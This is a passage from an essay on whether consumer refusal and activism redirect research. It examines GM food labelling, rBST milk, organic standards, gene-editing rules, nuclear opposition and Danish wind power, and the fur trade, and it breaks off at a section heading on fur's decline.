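Maine was a closer comparison, since it passed a labelling law at about the same time as Vermont, but its law could take effect only if other states passed similar ones, and they never did. Adalja and colleagues combined Maine counties into a "synthetic Vermont", weighting them so that cereal sales, prices and product ranges followed the same trends as in the real Vermont until April 2013. In May, Vermont's lower house passed its bill, and campaigners began holding events around the state. Over the next three years,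 the non-GMO share of cereal sales rose about 1.6 percentage points more in Vermont than in the synthetic Vermont. That difference is large relative to non-GMO cereals' average share of sales, which was 3.9% in the seven states that had labelling campaigns and 2.1% elsewhere.

The compulsory label itself did not significantly change the sales share of either GM or non-GMO cereals in the six months after the law took effect. Shoppers who wanted to avoid GM ingredients could already look for the voluntary label, and the new one was small and easy to miss. This result is less certain than the one for awareness because the estimate for GM cereals has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. The largest makers had also started labelling cereals nationwide in April 2016, so shoppers in Maine may have seen the same labels.

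This result is unusual in the dispute over whether buyers or laws matter more. The law affected sales mainly through the publicity it drew before anyone had to comply, and that publicity worked because a voluntary label already existed.

### Non-GMO shelves and GM fields

Despite these sales, more than 90% of the maize and soybeans that American farmers grow are still GM. Most of the maize becomes animal feed or fuel, so even a large switch to non-GMO ingredients in breakfast cereals would barely affect demand for GM seed. Seed companies can also easily supply the non-GMO market, because they usually develop a variety through ordinary crossing before adding GM traits and can sell the same variety without them.

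Food companies have served both kinds of customer too. The largest expansion of non-GMO cereals came in January 2016, when the average number per shop rose by 29.5%. Most of the growth came from Kashi, a brand owned by Kellogg's, which was among the biggest spenders against compulsory GM labels. Adalja and colleagues advise companies to treat such campaigns as a chance to add non-GMO products to their range. They point out that many firms responded to the organic standard by selling organic food alongside conventional food.

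Voluntary non-GMO labels create the separate market that sceptics about consumer refusal describe. Liaukonytė told Chicago Booth's *Why the New Federal GMO Food Labels Are Unlikely to Affect Sales* that she expects the voluntary label to become more important than the federal one, because "those who care about this attribute" have already made their choices. If she is right, seed companies can count on most of their market staying open to GM crops.

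### Milk without the hormone

Labels had a much greater effect on milk. In 1994, Monsanto began selling Posilac, its version of the milk-boosting hormone rBST, made using GM bacteria. The EU banned the hormone and Canada never approved it, but American farmers adopted it. Farm and Dairy's *Dairy Channel* reports that, in government surveys, the share of herds receiving it rose from 9.4% in 1996 to 15.2% in 2002, when 22.3% of cows were getting it. By 2013, the figures had fallen to 9.7% of herds and 14.7% of cows, according to Dairy Herd Management's *USDA Releases NAHMS 2014 Dairy Study*.

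The fall is more striking because large farms had always been the most likely to use the hormone. In the 2002 survey, 54.4% of herds with at least 500 cows received it, compared with 8.8% of those with fewer than 100. American dairy herds were getting larger throughout this period, so use of the hormone should have grown if nothing else had changed.

Dairies that sold milk from untreated cows had begun to advertise it. Monsanto sued some of them over the words "hormone free", arguing that all milk contains natural hormones (Scientific American, *Monsanto puts bovine growth hormone out to pasture*). Then large retailers changed their milk supplies. A campaigner quoted by Clute (2008) credited Walmart, Kroger and Starbucks with bringing the dispute to a tipping point. These buyers had more influence than their share of milk sales suggests, because a processor that pools milk from many farms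 has to collect and store milk from treated cows separately to sell both kinds. It is often simpler to make every farmer stop using the hormone.

The "hormone-free" label once gave a milk brand an advantage, but by 2008 so many brands used it that it only helped them keep up with competitors, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *'Hormone-free' milk spurs labeling debate*. A label that nearly every brand adopts therefore stops earning a premium that might have paid for research.

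Monsanto maintained in early 2008 that Posilac was still selling well, but in August it put the business up for sale after what *Monsanto Looks to Sell Dairy Hormone Business* (Martin and Pollack, 2008) called a struggle to gain consumer acceptance. The drug company Eli Lilly bought it for $300 million. It is unclear exactly when use declined, because Clute's figure of about 11% of cows in 2008 is lower than the government's figure for 2013. But processors continued to turn away milk from treated cows after the sale. *Close To 90 Percent Of Wisconsin Milk Will Be rBST Free* (WPR, 2017) reported that an industry representative expected close to 90% of the state's milk to be free of the hormone in 2018.

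A change in research is much harder to find. Posilac had been on the market for 14 years when Monsanto sold it, so the main work of developing it was long finished. Monsanto said it wanted to concentrate on seeds and weed control, according to AGCanada's *Monsanto unloads bovine hormone business*. It was already a leader in both, and its most important seeds were GM. The $300 million from the sale could even have helped pay for more research on GM crops.

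Elanco, the Eli Lilly division that took over Posilac, is the better candidate for redirection. In October 2017 it announced that it would seek a buyer for Posilac and focus its dairy investment on new products, including some for the most serious dairy herd diseases (Agri Marketing's *Elanco Announces Strategic Shift in Its Dairy Portfolio Focus*). Its president, Jeff Simmons, spoke of meeting farmers' unmet needs but still called rBST an important innovation, according to Agri007's *Elanco posts rBST plant for sale* (2017). The shrinking American market probably made the decision easier, but Elanco might have moved on from such an old product anyway.

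Other buyers also kept the hormone on the market. A Brazilian company acquired the business and restarted production at the factory in Georgia in May 2019. According to Associated Press (2019), the company hoped the factory would give it an advantage in Brazil over a rival that obtained its hormone from South Korea. Although American shoppers and retailers had driven the hormone out of most of their own milk supply, companies elsewhere were still competing to sell it.

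### The organic standard

Organic certification is more demanding than a label that rules out one ingredient. Organic farmers have to give up most synthetic pesticides and fertilisers as well as GM seed, so they need other ways to control weeds, pests and disease.

Public pressure strongly influenced the American ban on GM methods in organic farming. In December 1997, the US Department of Agriculture published a draft national standard that left open whether organic farmers could use GM crops, irradiation and sewage sludge. The department received more than 275,000 comments, most of them hostile. It withdrew the draft, and its final standard, published in December 2000, banned all three.

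This was an unusual law because it only controlled the use of a word. Farmers could still grow GM crops, and shops could still sell them. The commenters had protected a market for people who refused GM food without closing the larger market to anyone. Organic food was then about 1% of American food sales, and losing that share would not have stopped the $100 million project in the earlier example.

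The US organic market has since grown to roughly $70 billion a year, or about 6% of food sales. Less than 1% of American farmland is organic, partly because the country imports a lot of organic food. In the EU, about 11% of farmland is organic, and the target is 25% by 2030.

Public research on organic farming has also grown, from a very low level. The main American grant programme for it received $3 million a year under a 2002 law and $50 million in 2023. That is less than 2% of the Department of Agriculture's research spending, which exceeds $3 billion a year. By this measure, organic farming's share of research spending is smaller than its share of food sales but larger than its share of farmland. The programme's budget excludes general research on soils, insects and plant diseases, which also benefits organic farmers. Private spending is harder to estimate because companies rarely report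 organic research separately.

Congress funded these grants with public money, not from the premium shoppers paid for organic food. Consumer demand had made organic growers and their supporters numerous enough to lobby for the grants.

### Why ecological methods attracted less research

In *How agricultural research systems shape a technological regime that develops genetic engineering* (2009), Vanloqueren and Baret asked why genetic engineering had attracted so much more research than agroecology, which applies ecological science to the design of farms. An agroecologist might mix several varieties of wheat in one field so that disease spreads less easily, or plant trees among crops. Organic farmers use many of these methods, but other farmers can too.

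Vanloqueren and Baret drew on policy documents, earlier studies, and interviews with scientists and people working with five crops in Belgium and Argentina. They found that several ordinary features of research favoured genetic engineering and reinforced one another.

Patents gave companies a reason to invest in genetic engineering. In 1980, the US Supreme Court allowed a patent on a modified microorganism, and patents on plants followed. A company can patent a gene that makes maize resist insects and charge for every bag of seed, but it can't easily charge for the idea of planting trees among wheat. Many of the benefits of those trees, such as carbon storage and wildlife, also go to people other than the farmer. Companies therefore left most agroecological research to the public sector.

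Governments wanted research that would help national industries compete, and they encouraged public institutes to partner with companies. A researcher seeking European funding told Vanloqueren and Baret that every successful project needed a molecular biologist. Meanwhile, some American universities were losing plant and animal breeders as their biotechnology departments grew.

Scientific career incentives also favored genetic engineering over agroecology. A molecular biologist can confirm within days that a gene has entered a plant, and can often publish each step of the work separately. Researchers who wanted to show that mixtures of rice varieties reduced disease needed more than 3,000 hectares of Chinese fields. Trials that combine wheat with walnut trees take years to produce publishable results, longer than many grants last. Vanloqueren and Baret searched *Nature*, *Science* and a third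 leading journal and found 358 papers on genetic engineering and one on agroecological engineering. The comparison exaggerates the gap in farming research, because the term "genetic engineering" is also used in medicine.

Researchers also tended to treat farmers' reluctance to adopt ecological methods as permanent, while expecting European consumers' opposition to GM crops to pass. Developers who shared that expectation had little reason to let a boycott deter them. Many scientists also thought agroecological methods were for organic farmers, and so saw research on them as serving a small market. The organic label may have reinforced this view by tying the methods to a niche, though any farmer could use them. East German farmers, for instance, planted mixtures of barley varieties on 350,000 hectares between 1984 and 1990 and cut fungicide use by 80%.

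These advantages accumulated. Laboratories had bought equipment, scientists had trained in molecular methods, and changing direction would have cost them money and damaged their reputations. Economists use the term lock-in for cases like this, where an early lead makes it hard to switch, even to an alternative that might have been better in the long run.

Vanloqueren and Baret explain persuasively how the advantages worked together, but they did not measure how much each one mattered. They also chose not to judge which approach was more productive, so they can't rule out that genetic engineering received more money partly because it was more promising.

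Their most important point about refusal is that Greenpeace and the Soil Association, a British organic farming charity, put more effort into stopping GM crops than into demanding research on alternatives. Slowing one line of research does not automatically help another. During Europe's halt on GM approvals, some EU money for GM plant research went to health research instead, which was of no use to organic farmers.

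### Research that organic farming did attract

Organic rules have led to new research when they left farmers with a problem that existing products couldn't solve. Conventional growers can plant sweetcorn in cold spring soil because seed companies coat the seed with fungicide. Organic growers can't use the coating, and much of their seed rotted. Martin Diffley, a Minnesota farmer, took the problem to plant breeders at the University of Wisconsin. They worked with him and the Organic Seed Alliance, a nonprofit, to select plants that came up reliably in cool soil. The variety, Who Gets Kissed?, went on sale in 2014. Breeders with conventional customers had little reason to pursue this trait, so organic demand very probably explains the project.

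It was also small and relied on a public university. The variety is open-pollinated, so farmers can save its seed and replant it. That suits many organic growers but gives a company less to sell each year than a hybrid, which farmers have to buy again.

Pest control has attracted more commercial interest. Organic farmers can release insects that eat or infect pests, a form of biological control. Vanloqueren and Baret place it between genetic engineering and agroecology because companies can patent methods of rearing the insects but not the idea of encouraging natural enemies. Companies still invested more in agricultural biotechnology than in biological control between 1976 and 2000. Conventional greenhouse growers also buy these insects, often because pests have become resistant to sprays, so the research can't be credited to organic farming alone.

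Sometimes a company only has to adapt an existing product to serve the organic market. Dow developed spinosad, an insecticide made by a soil bacterium, for conventional farmers and later sold a new formulation that met organic rules.

### Gene editing and the non-GMO label

The most valuable response to GM refusal may be gene editing, which makes it harder to separate GM from non-GM crops. Older genetic engineering usually inserts a gene from another species. In gene editing, scientists use a protein that cuts DNA at a chosen place. The cell often repairs the cut imperfectly, and the small error can switch a gene off. The finished plant need not contain foreign DNA. Developers may insert a gene for the cutting protein, but they can then select offspring that didn't inherit it.

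The best-known gene-editing method, CRISPR, dates from 2012. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) lists several earlier ones, including TALEN, which the Minnesota company Calyxt used on soybeans. Calyxt switched off genes that turn oleic acid into a less stable fat. The resulting oil lasts longer in a fryer, and in 2019 Calyxt began selling it to food companies as non-GMO. American disclosure rules do not require a label if conventional breeding could have produced the same change. But the Non-GMO Project counts gene-edited crops as GM, so Calyxt could use the words "non-GMO" but not the Project's label.

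DuPont and Monsanto had already developed soybeans with similar oil using older GM methods. Calyxt pursued the same product with gene editing, and one attraction of this method was that the company could sell the oil to buyers who avoided GM ingredients. A lasting move from one method to the other would count as redirection, as defined here, if refusal had caused it. But scientists did not develop gene editing to satisfy shoppers, and crop developers would have adopted it anyway, as medical researchers did, because it is faster and more precise than the older methods. Refusal could at most have influenced how crop developers used it, by making edits without foreign DNA more attractive. Even with the non-GMO claim, Calyxt never made a profit, and it merged with another gene-editing company, Cibus, in 2023.

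### Europe's new rules

In Europe, gene editing offered no such advantage after a 2018 court ruling placed edited crops under the GM rules. A new EU regulation reverses much of that ruling's effect. According to the European Commission, it became law on 17 June 2026 and came into force on 16 July, but will apply only from 17 July 2028. Until then, developers still have to follow the old GM rules.

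The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding, with limits on the number and size of the changes. Developers can alter the plant's own DNA or insert material from plants that breeders could cross with it. Once regulators confirm that a plant belongs in category 1, it is exempt from the GM rules, and food made from it needs no GM label. Plants with more complex changes fall into category 2 and still need authorisation, tracing and labels. Plants with genes from species that could not be crossed with them remain subject to the existing GM laws.

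Shoppers therefore won't be able to tell from an ordinary food label whether a product contains a category 1 plant. Laboratory tests often can't identify these plants either, because an edited plant may have the same DNA sequence as a conventionally bred one. AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026) reports that Luigi Tozzi of the campaign group Safe Food Advocacy Europe complained of "invisible and undetectable" plants with no labelling or traceability requirements. That is true of food, but seed sold to farmers must carry a label, and a public database will list every approved category 1 plant. A food company that wants to avoid these plants can ask its farmers which seed they planted.

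Organic farmers may not use gene-edited plants from either category, although the ban on category 1 is provisional while the EU considers whether editing fits organic principles. The organic label will remain the simplest way for European shoppers to refuse gene editing. Accidental traces of category 1 plants will not break the organic rules, which spares farmers some expense but means that organic food may contain such traces.

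Category 1 gives companies a way to sell altered crops without a GM label. But the rules also discourage two kinds of crop, because a plant edited to tolerate weedkiller or to produce a known insecticidal substance can't enter category 1, however small the change. Crops with those two traits covered 99% of the world's GM area when Vanloqueren and Baret wrote. Plants edited for other traits, such as resistance to disease or drought, can enter category 1. Developers now have a financial reason to prefer a disease-resistant wheat to a weedkiller-tolerant one in Europe.

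If developers respond, the law will have caused part of the change. The EU's stated reasons for the exclusions are resistant weeds, heavier use of weedkillers and harm to pollinators, which opponents of GM crops had warned about for years. Lower approval costs should also help crops with small markets, such as vegetables. The European Parliament and Council note that researchers are already using the new techniques on a wider range of crops and traits than older GM methods produced.

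None of this would move research towards ecological farming. Gene-edited seed fits existing farms, companies can patent it, and laboratories can develop it with the skills and equipment they already have. Vanloqueren and Baret's account suggests that when refusal makes one method less profitable, researchers will turn to the most similar method that buyers or regulators accept, which may be very different from the one campaigners wanted.

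## Nuclear power: opposition where customers could not choose

Unlike shoppers who objected to GM food, people who objected to nuclear power in the 1970s usually could not buy an alternative. Their local utility had a monopoly and all its power stations fed the same grid, so a household could avoid buying nuclear electricity only by not buying electricity at all.

From 1973, the Dutch government added 3% to electricity bills to help pay for an experimental reactor at Kalkar, near the border in West Germany, and some households refused to pay the surcharge. But most opponents acted as citizens rather than customers, by occupying building sites, going to court, and campaigning in referendums and elections. Nuclear power is therefore weak evidence about boycotts, though Denmark is the strongest case for saying that opposition to one technology helped to create another.

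### What opponents stopped

Austria finished building a nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, on the Danube, in 1978. That November, 50.5% of voters rejected it in a referendum, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes, and the plant never opened. Some who voted no may have been voting against Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, who had hinted that he would resign if he lost. The vote kept nuclear plants out of Austria but hardly affected research, since the reactor's design came from a West German company that went on building others.

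In West Germany, protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in 1975 and eventually defeated the project. Ten years later, they turned to Wackersdorf in Bavaria, where the industry planned to build a plant to recover uranium and plutonium from used fuel. According to Koopmans and Duyvendak's *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, about 80,000 people demonstrated there less than a month before the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. The industry gave up the plant in 1989 and had its fuel reprocessed in France instead, where it was cheaper.

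Kalkar matters more for research because it was the prototype for a new kind of reactor, the fast breeder. A fast breeder makes plutonium from uranium that ordinary reactors can't burn, and so produces more fuel than it uses. After Chernobyl, the Social Democratic government of North Rhine-Westphalia refused to license the finished reactor. The federal government abandoned it in 1991, after the project had cost about 7 billion marks. But breeders had lost much of their purpose by then, since uranium had stayed cheap. France had built a larger one, Superphénix, and decided to close it in 1997, when the Greens were in government.

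### Why France kept building

France built its reactors despite strong early opposition. Koopmans and Duyvendak describe the French movement of the late 1970s as the largest in Europe, and French protesters had helped to occupy Wyhl.

*Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (Kitschelt, 1986) explained the differences between four countries by how easily outsiders could influence a decision and how well the government could carry it out. Sweden and the United States were relatively open to outsiders, while France and West Germany were relatively closed. The Swedish and French governments were good at carrying out their plans, and the American and West German governments were not. Opponents tended to work through parties, hearings and votes where the system was open, and to turn to confrontation where it was closed.

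The delays fit the second feature better than the first. After the controversy had peaked, reactors were an average of 74 months behind schedule in the United States and 42 in West Germany, but only 17 in Sweden and 16 in France. Opponents often went to court in all of these countries except Sweden, according to *Political Frames and Legal Activity*. Kitschelt found that no appeals court in the United States or West Germany had permanently revoked a reactor's licence. But a lawsuit could still hurt a utility by adding months of interest on its construction loans.

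Four countries are too few to test a theory with four combinations. In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb compared 18 countries, measuring success by the share of planned reactors each had cancelled or closed before Chernobyl. The strength of the movement did not predict its success. Opponents did better where political parties disagreed about nuclear power, and best in countries that had not yet started building. The openness of the political system made a clear difference only when Kolb excluded those countries. He suggests that a government that has already spent heavily on reactors is hard to persuade, so opponents need ways to obstruct it. But these factors often occurred together, and their effects are hard to separate with so few countries.

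Public opinion explains less than one might expect. Koopmans and Duyvendak compared the nuclear share of electricity that eight countries planned in 1974 with the share they had in 1988. They also calculated opponents' lead over supporters in surveys (a minus sign means supporters led). The Swiss opinion figures come from referendums in 1979 and 1990.

| Country | Planned share | Share in 1988 | Opponents' lead, 1978 | Opponents' lead, 1987 |
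|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 68% | 70% | 2 | −3 |
| Belgium | 50% | 66% | 12 | 6 |
| Switzerland | 44% | 37% | −2 | 10 |
| West Germany | 47% | 34% | 11 | 19 |
| United Kingdom | 43% | 19% | −32 | 1 |
| Netherlands | 43% | 5% | 26 | 27 |
| Italy | 43% | 0% | −24 | 46 |
| Denmark | 23% | 0% | −3 | 49 |

In 1978, opponents of nuclear power were slightly ahead in France and slightly behind in Denmark. Koopmans and Duyvendak conclude that opinion followed events, as people came to accept reactors they saw no chance of stopping. Italy does not fit this pattern well, because Chernobyl had turned Italians against nuclear power before they voted against it in a referendum in November 1987. The British cuts resulted mainly from the industry's own problems, not from protest. Kolb adds that 1974 is a misleading starting point, because France and Belgium enlarged their plans after the 1973 oil crisis.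 By 1988, they had built roughly what the later plans called for.

### Protest or cost?

American utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, 4 in 1975 and 2 in 1978. Orders had almost stopped before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979, and the utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Electricity demand was growing much more slowly than they had expected, interest rates had risen, and reactors were costing far more than their builders had promised. Customers contributed to the collapse by using less electricity than forecast, but they did so mostly because it had become expensive.

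Opponents may have caused some of the extra cost. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in American states with more pro-environmental politics, while coal plants did not. If the cause were higher wages or stricter building rules in those states, their coal plants should have cost more too. Environmentalists paid much less attention to coal at the time, and some preferred it to nuclear power. The pattern suggests but does not prove that protest can affect an industry without any customer leaving, by making its product more expensive.

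According to Kitschelt, the growing controversy prompted governments to spend more on nuclear safety studies, and the results led to new requirements and further delays. The EU later responded similarly to the controversy over GM crops by spending more on safety research.

### Measuring the effect of Chernobyl

Koopmans and Duyvendak found that after Chernobyl, the number of anti-nuclear protests rose steeply in West Germany, slightly in France and Switzerland, and not at all in the Netherlands. The Dutch government faced an election within weeks and quickly postponed its decision on two new plants, leaving opponents with little to protest against.

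Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, tried to measure the accident's effect on construction. They studied the 34 countries that have ever built a nuclear plant and calculated how many operating reactors each one gained or lost every year. Their basic equation is

*y* = *β* × *Post* + *ΓX* + *γ* + *ε*.

Here *y* is a country's gain in reactors in a given year, and *Post* is 1 after Chernobyl and 0 before. *X* stands for other influences, such as income per person, *γ* is a constant for each country, and *ε* is the remaining variation. *β* is the change after the accident. The average country added 0.3 to 0.7 fewer reactors a year, depending on which other factors were taken into account. In democracies, which had 294 of the world's 363 reactors in 1985, the fall was 0.7 to 1.2 a year. In other countries, it was between zero and 0.3.

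These figures probably overstate the accident's effect. News of Chernobyl reached every country at about the same time, so there is no unaffected group to compare against, and *β* also includes the effects of anything else that changed in the mid-1980s, such as the collapse in oil prices. The study also counts reactors when they start operating, often a decade after utilities ordered them. Many of the American reactors missing from the late 1980s were ones that utilities had cancelled or decided not to order in the 1970s. Worldwide capacity kept growing after the accident, though more slowly (GZERO Media, 2026).

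Makarin and colleagues also looked at who used the public's fear. After Chernobyl, members of the US Congress became more likely to vote against nuclear power when they received more money from fossil fuel companies, which had not been true before. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions began to speak against nuclear power much more often. Part of the opposition therefore came from nuclear power's competitors, who had more to gain from a halt than any customer did.

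### Where the research money went

In 1974, when the data begin, members of the International Energy Agency (IEA), mostly wealthy countries, spent 75% of their public energy research money on nuclear power. By 2022, the share was 20%, according to the IEA's *Energy Technology RD&D Budgets Data Explorer* (2023). Research appears to have moved from nuclear power to its alternatives, as the movement had wanted.

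The dollar amounts make it much less likely that opponents shifted research money from reactors to renewables, because one budget should then have grown as the other shrank. Bloomberg's *Nuclear Is Out, Hydrogen Is In* (2023) reports that nuclear research received nearly $8 billion a year in the mid-1970s, adjusted for inflation, and that this rose by more than half by the early 1980s. Nuclear budgets were therefore growing during the largest protests of the 1970s. They then fell to between $4 billion and $5 billion by the mid-1990s, but spending on renewable energy fell too, because governments cut both when oil became cheap. Renewable spending dropped below $1 billion in 1986 and exceeded that level only twice before 2002.

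Renewables' share of the funding did rise later, from 7% in 1990 to 22% in 2010. By then, governments were worried about climate change, which gave them a reason to fund wind and solar power whatever they thought of nuclear power.

Protest may still have affected nuclear budgets in particular countries. The figures include demonstration plants, so abandoning a reactor like Kalkar reduces them. Over 20 years that included the 2011 Fukushima disaster, Japan cut nuclear power's share of its energy research from 69% to 36%, according to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems. However, the series counts fusion as nuclear research and covers governments and state-owned companies but not private ones, according to the IEA's *Energy Technology RD&D Budgets 2020* (2020).

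### Denmark's turn to wind

When oil prices soared in 1973, Denmark got about 90% of its energy from imported oil, and its utilities wanted to build nuclear plants. Opponents founded a national campaign, known as OOA, in January 1974. Its smiling sun badge, reading "Nuclear power? No thanks", spread around the world. In 1975, other activists founded the organisation now called VedvarendeEnergi to promote renewable energy. Danish campaigners were therefore working for an alternative from early on, which most opponents of GM crops never did to the same extent.

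The most famous result is a wind turbine beside a group of schools at Tvind, in western Jutland. According to Tvindkraft's *How it began*, the builders' own account, the teachers thought opponents of nuclear power had few working alternatives to point to. In 1975, they advertised in a national newspaper for people to help build a windmill. The teachers paid for it from their pooled salaries, and volunteers built it over three years with advice from engineers. It started up in 1978 as the largest wind turbine in the world, with fibreglass blades 27 metres long, and it still produces electricity.

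Nobody mass-produced the Tvind turbine, but its blades influenced the machines that followed. Small workshops could make a tower and a gearbox but struggled to make blades that would not break. Erik Grove-Nielsen, a young Danish engineer, adapted the Tvind builders' way of fixing the blade to the hub and sold smaller blades to anyone. Around 1980, established manufacturers such as Vestas, Nordtank and Bonus, which had been making products like cranes, road tankers and irrigation equipment, began making turbines.

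The state also changed what it researched. Denmark had founded the Risø laboratory in the 1950s to develop nuclear energy. In 1978, Risø opened a test station for wind turbines, and from 1979 the government paid buyers 30% of the price of any turbine whose design the station had approved. The laboratory learned from manufacturers' failures. It became one of the world's leading centres of wind research and shut its last large research reactor in 2000.

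In March 1985, more than a year before Chernobyl, the Danish parliament decided to exclude nuclear power from the country's energy plans. Danish companies were already exporting thousands of wind turbines by then, so the decision can't have created that industry. If opposition to nuclear power helped create it, it must have done so earlier, while the utilities' plans were still undecided.

The oil crisis is the obvious rival explanation for Denmark's choice of wind. Johansen, in *Blowing in the wind*, finds that Danish policy first aimed to diversify the country's energy and make it more independent, and only later aimed at sustainability. High oil prices explain why Denmark wanted a new source of energy, but not why it chose wind, since France faced the same crisis and responded by building reactors. Denmark did have some advantages for wind power that didn't depend on its activists. It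 is windy, it had no reactor manufacturer to protect, and Danes had been generating electricity from wind since the 1890s. A three-bladed turbine built at Gedser in 1957 had run for a decade and had the basic design that later manufacturers used.

The activists' efforts would not have produced an industry without subsidies. Many early Danish turbines were exported to California, where investors received generous tax credits. When these ended in the mid-1980s and Denmark cut its own support, sales collapsed and Vestas had to suspend payments to its creditors. But public money alone did not produce good turbines, as the United States and West Germany found when they paid large engineering companies to develop giant machines, most of which failed. The Danish companies started with small machines, sold them to farmers and groups of neighbours, and improved each model after seeing what broke.

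For many years, coal rather than wind took the place of the reactors that Denmark had turned down, while natural gas and district heating replaced many oil boilers, as VedvarendeEnergi's *40 gode aar uden atomkraft* (2025) recounts. In a thesis on the subject, Mortensen writes that people in the 1970s and 1980s valued wind as a future alternative to nuclear power but kept it at the margins of the energy system. Wind supplied about 2% of Danish electricity in 1990. By 2024, it provided 58% of the electricity Denmark generated, according to World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Energy in Denmark*.

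There is therefore a good case that the Danish movement redirected research, at least in Denmark. It probably affected wind technology elsewhere too, because the modern industry developed from the small Danish machines rather than the very large American and German ones. It did little to reduce nuclear research worldwide, since Denmark would have bought its reactors from abroad. As consumers, Danes made a difference by buying rather than refusing, as tens of thousands of households bought shares in local turbines and gave manufacturers a market while they were still learning. Large corporations later moved in, as Hess found, and Siemens bought Bonus in 2004.

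### When customers could choose

Germany let households choose their electricity supplier from 1998 and Austria from 2001, and the rest of the EU had to follow by 2007. People could then refuse nuclear power without giving up electricity, by signing up for a green tariff. Their homes still drew the same electricity from the shared grid, so the switch changed only the supplier's accounts.

The EU's system relies on certificates called guarantees of origin. A wind farm or dam receives one for each megawatt-hour it generates and can sell it separately from the electricity. A supplier can therefore buy power from a nuclear plant, buy enough certificates from a Norwegian dam to cover it, and sell the power as green. Iceland has no nuclear plants, but its producers sold so many certificates abroad that official statistics showed Icelandic customers using nuclear electricity.

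For much of the 2010s, a certificate cost less than €1. A household using 3,500 kilowatt-hours a year needs 3.5 certificates, so its choice brought renewable producers less than €3.50 a year. Most of that went to dams that had been paid off decades earlier and would have run anyway. The price was too low to give anyone a reason to build wind farms or research better ones.

Austria went further than most countries by tightening its labelling law after Fukushima. From 2015, suppliers needed a guarantee of origin for every unit of electricity they sold. Nuclear power disappeared from official figures, but Austria still imported electricity from neighbours with reactors, and suppliers could comply by buying Norwegian certificates. If enough countries did the same, certificates might become scarce and expensive enough to pay for new plants, but Austria was too small to cause this alone.

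Some tariffs do finance construction. In the Black Forest town of Schönau, residents who had begun organising after Chernobyl bought the local grid in 1997. Their company now sells electricity throughout Germany and spends part of the price on new renewable plants. But such suppliers have had much less effect than Germany's renewable energy law of 2000, which guaranteed producers a fixed price for 20 years and spread the cost across electricity customers generally. Renewables grew from about 6% of German electricity in 2000 to more than half in 2023. Producers that received this support could not also sell guarantees of origin, so customers on green tariffs were often paying for Norwegian hydropower instead. Green tariffs have the same weakness that Broccardo and colleagues found in boycotts, which is that only volunteers pay.

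### The return of nuclear power

Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, an exit that Harrison thinks protest made somewhat more likely. Other governments have since moved back toward nuclear power. In May 2025, Belgium's parliament repealed its 2003 law to phase out nuclear power, and Denmark began a formal review of its 1985 decision against nuclear power. That same month, President Trump signed four executive orders meant to speed up reactor approvals and quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050.

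The American policy may not last either. *When Power Becomes a Liability*, a Substack essay, warns that the policy could turn the public against nuclear power again. Within weeks of the orders, Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission without giving a cause, which raised doubts about the reactor safety regulator's independence. Concern about climate change had won nuclear power new supporters, but they may withdraw their support if they stop trusting the regulator.

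Large customers have also started choosing nuclear power specifically. In September 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy electricity for 20 years from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which had closed in 2019 because it was losing money. Meta made a similar agreement for a plant in Illinois in June 2025, and Google made one for a closed reactor in Iowa that October. Unlike a household's green certificate, a 20-year contract can determine whether a reactor runs, because the owner can borrow against the promised income.

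Some of the money is going into research that governments had abandoned. In January 2026, Meta agreed to help fund new reactors from TerraPower, co-founded by Bill Gates. Like Kalkar, TerraPower's design is a fast reactor cooled by liquid sodium, but the company does not plan to use it to breed fuel. Public budgets had already begun to recover. IEA members' spending on nuclear research rose by about $1.5 billion between 2016 and 2021, according to ITIF's *Public Energy RDD Budgets for IEA Members Increased in 2021* (2022). Newer figures reported by the energy industry site Enlit show that nuclear power's share has stopped falling.

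Companies could return to nuclear power partly because others had kept building reactors. Makarin and colleagues list 51 reactors under construction in 2019, only five of them in the United States or in Western and Central Europe. China was building each of its reactors in four to six years, while American and European companies had lost much of their experience. Opposition had therefore held back nuclear power in some countries for decades without ending its development.

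Thirty or forty years may have been long enough for an opponent who wanted to avoid accidents and waste in one country, but a ban leaves the technology available to any later government that wants it. The Danish turbines gave Denmark another option. It can now compare a new reactor with a wind industry that did not exist when the utilities first asked for a reactor, and it will still have the wind farms if it lifts its ban.

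## Fur: refusal in one region and demand in another

Fur is easier for consumers to refuse than nuclear electricity. Western shoppers began turning away from it in the 1980s, but demand later grew in China and Russia. This makes the fur trade a good case for studying leakage to other buyers.

### Western refusal and the boom of 2013

In the mid-1980s, the British group Lynx ran cinema and billboard advertisements meant to make fur coats embarrassing, and Harrods closed its fur department in 1990. In the United States, retail fur sales fell from about $1.8 billion a year in the late 1980s to about $1 billion in the early 1990s. Campaigning was not the only cause, since farms had produced too many pelts and the economy was in recession. By the mid-2000s, American sales had returned to roughly their late-1980s level, before adjusting for inflation.

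Fur farmers had meanwhile found customers elsewhere. Danish exporters first sold mainly to Europe, but from the early 1980s they turned to Hong Kong and China, which soon bought most of their pelts, according to *Minkavlens historie i Danmark 1930-2021*, a history of Danish mink farming (Hansen, 2022). Denmark exported about 98% of what it produced, so the opinions of Danish shoppers hardly affected its farmers. By 2010, China was the biggest buyer of mink pelts and Russia was the other major retail market, according to the trade group Fur Commission USA (2010).

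World production of farmed mink grew accordingly, from about 33 million pelts in 1993 to 55.8 million in 2007, then a record, and later rose well above that. The 1993 figure follows from an estimate of Russia's share in Hansen's *The global fur industry 2016-17* (2017), and the 2007 figure comes from Faunalytics' *US Mink*. The value of Danish fur exports peaked in 2013 at 12.8 billion kroner.

The sceptics are right that Western refusal did not stop the industry from growing, but rising demand in Asia explains the growth better than leakage does. Leakage requires pelts to get cheaper, and in the years before 2013 prices and production both rose. Chinese buyers were mostly buying more because they had more money. They would probably have done so even if no Western shopper had refused fur, though they might have had to pay more.

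### Ten years of decline

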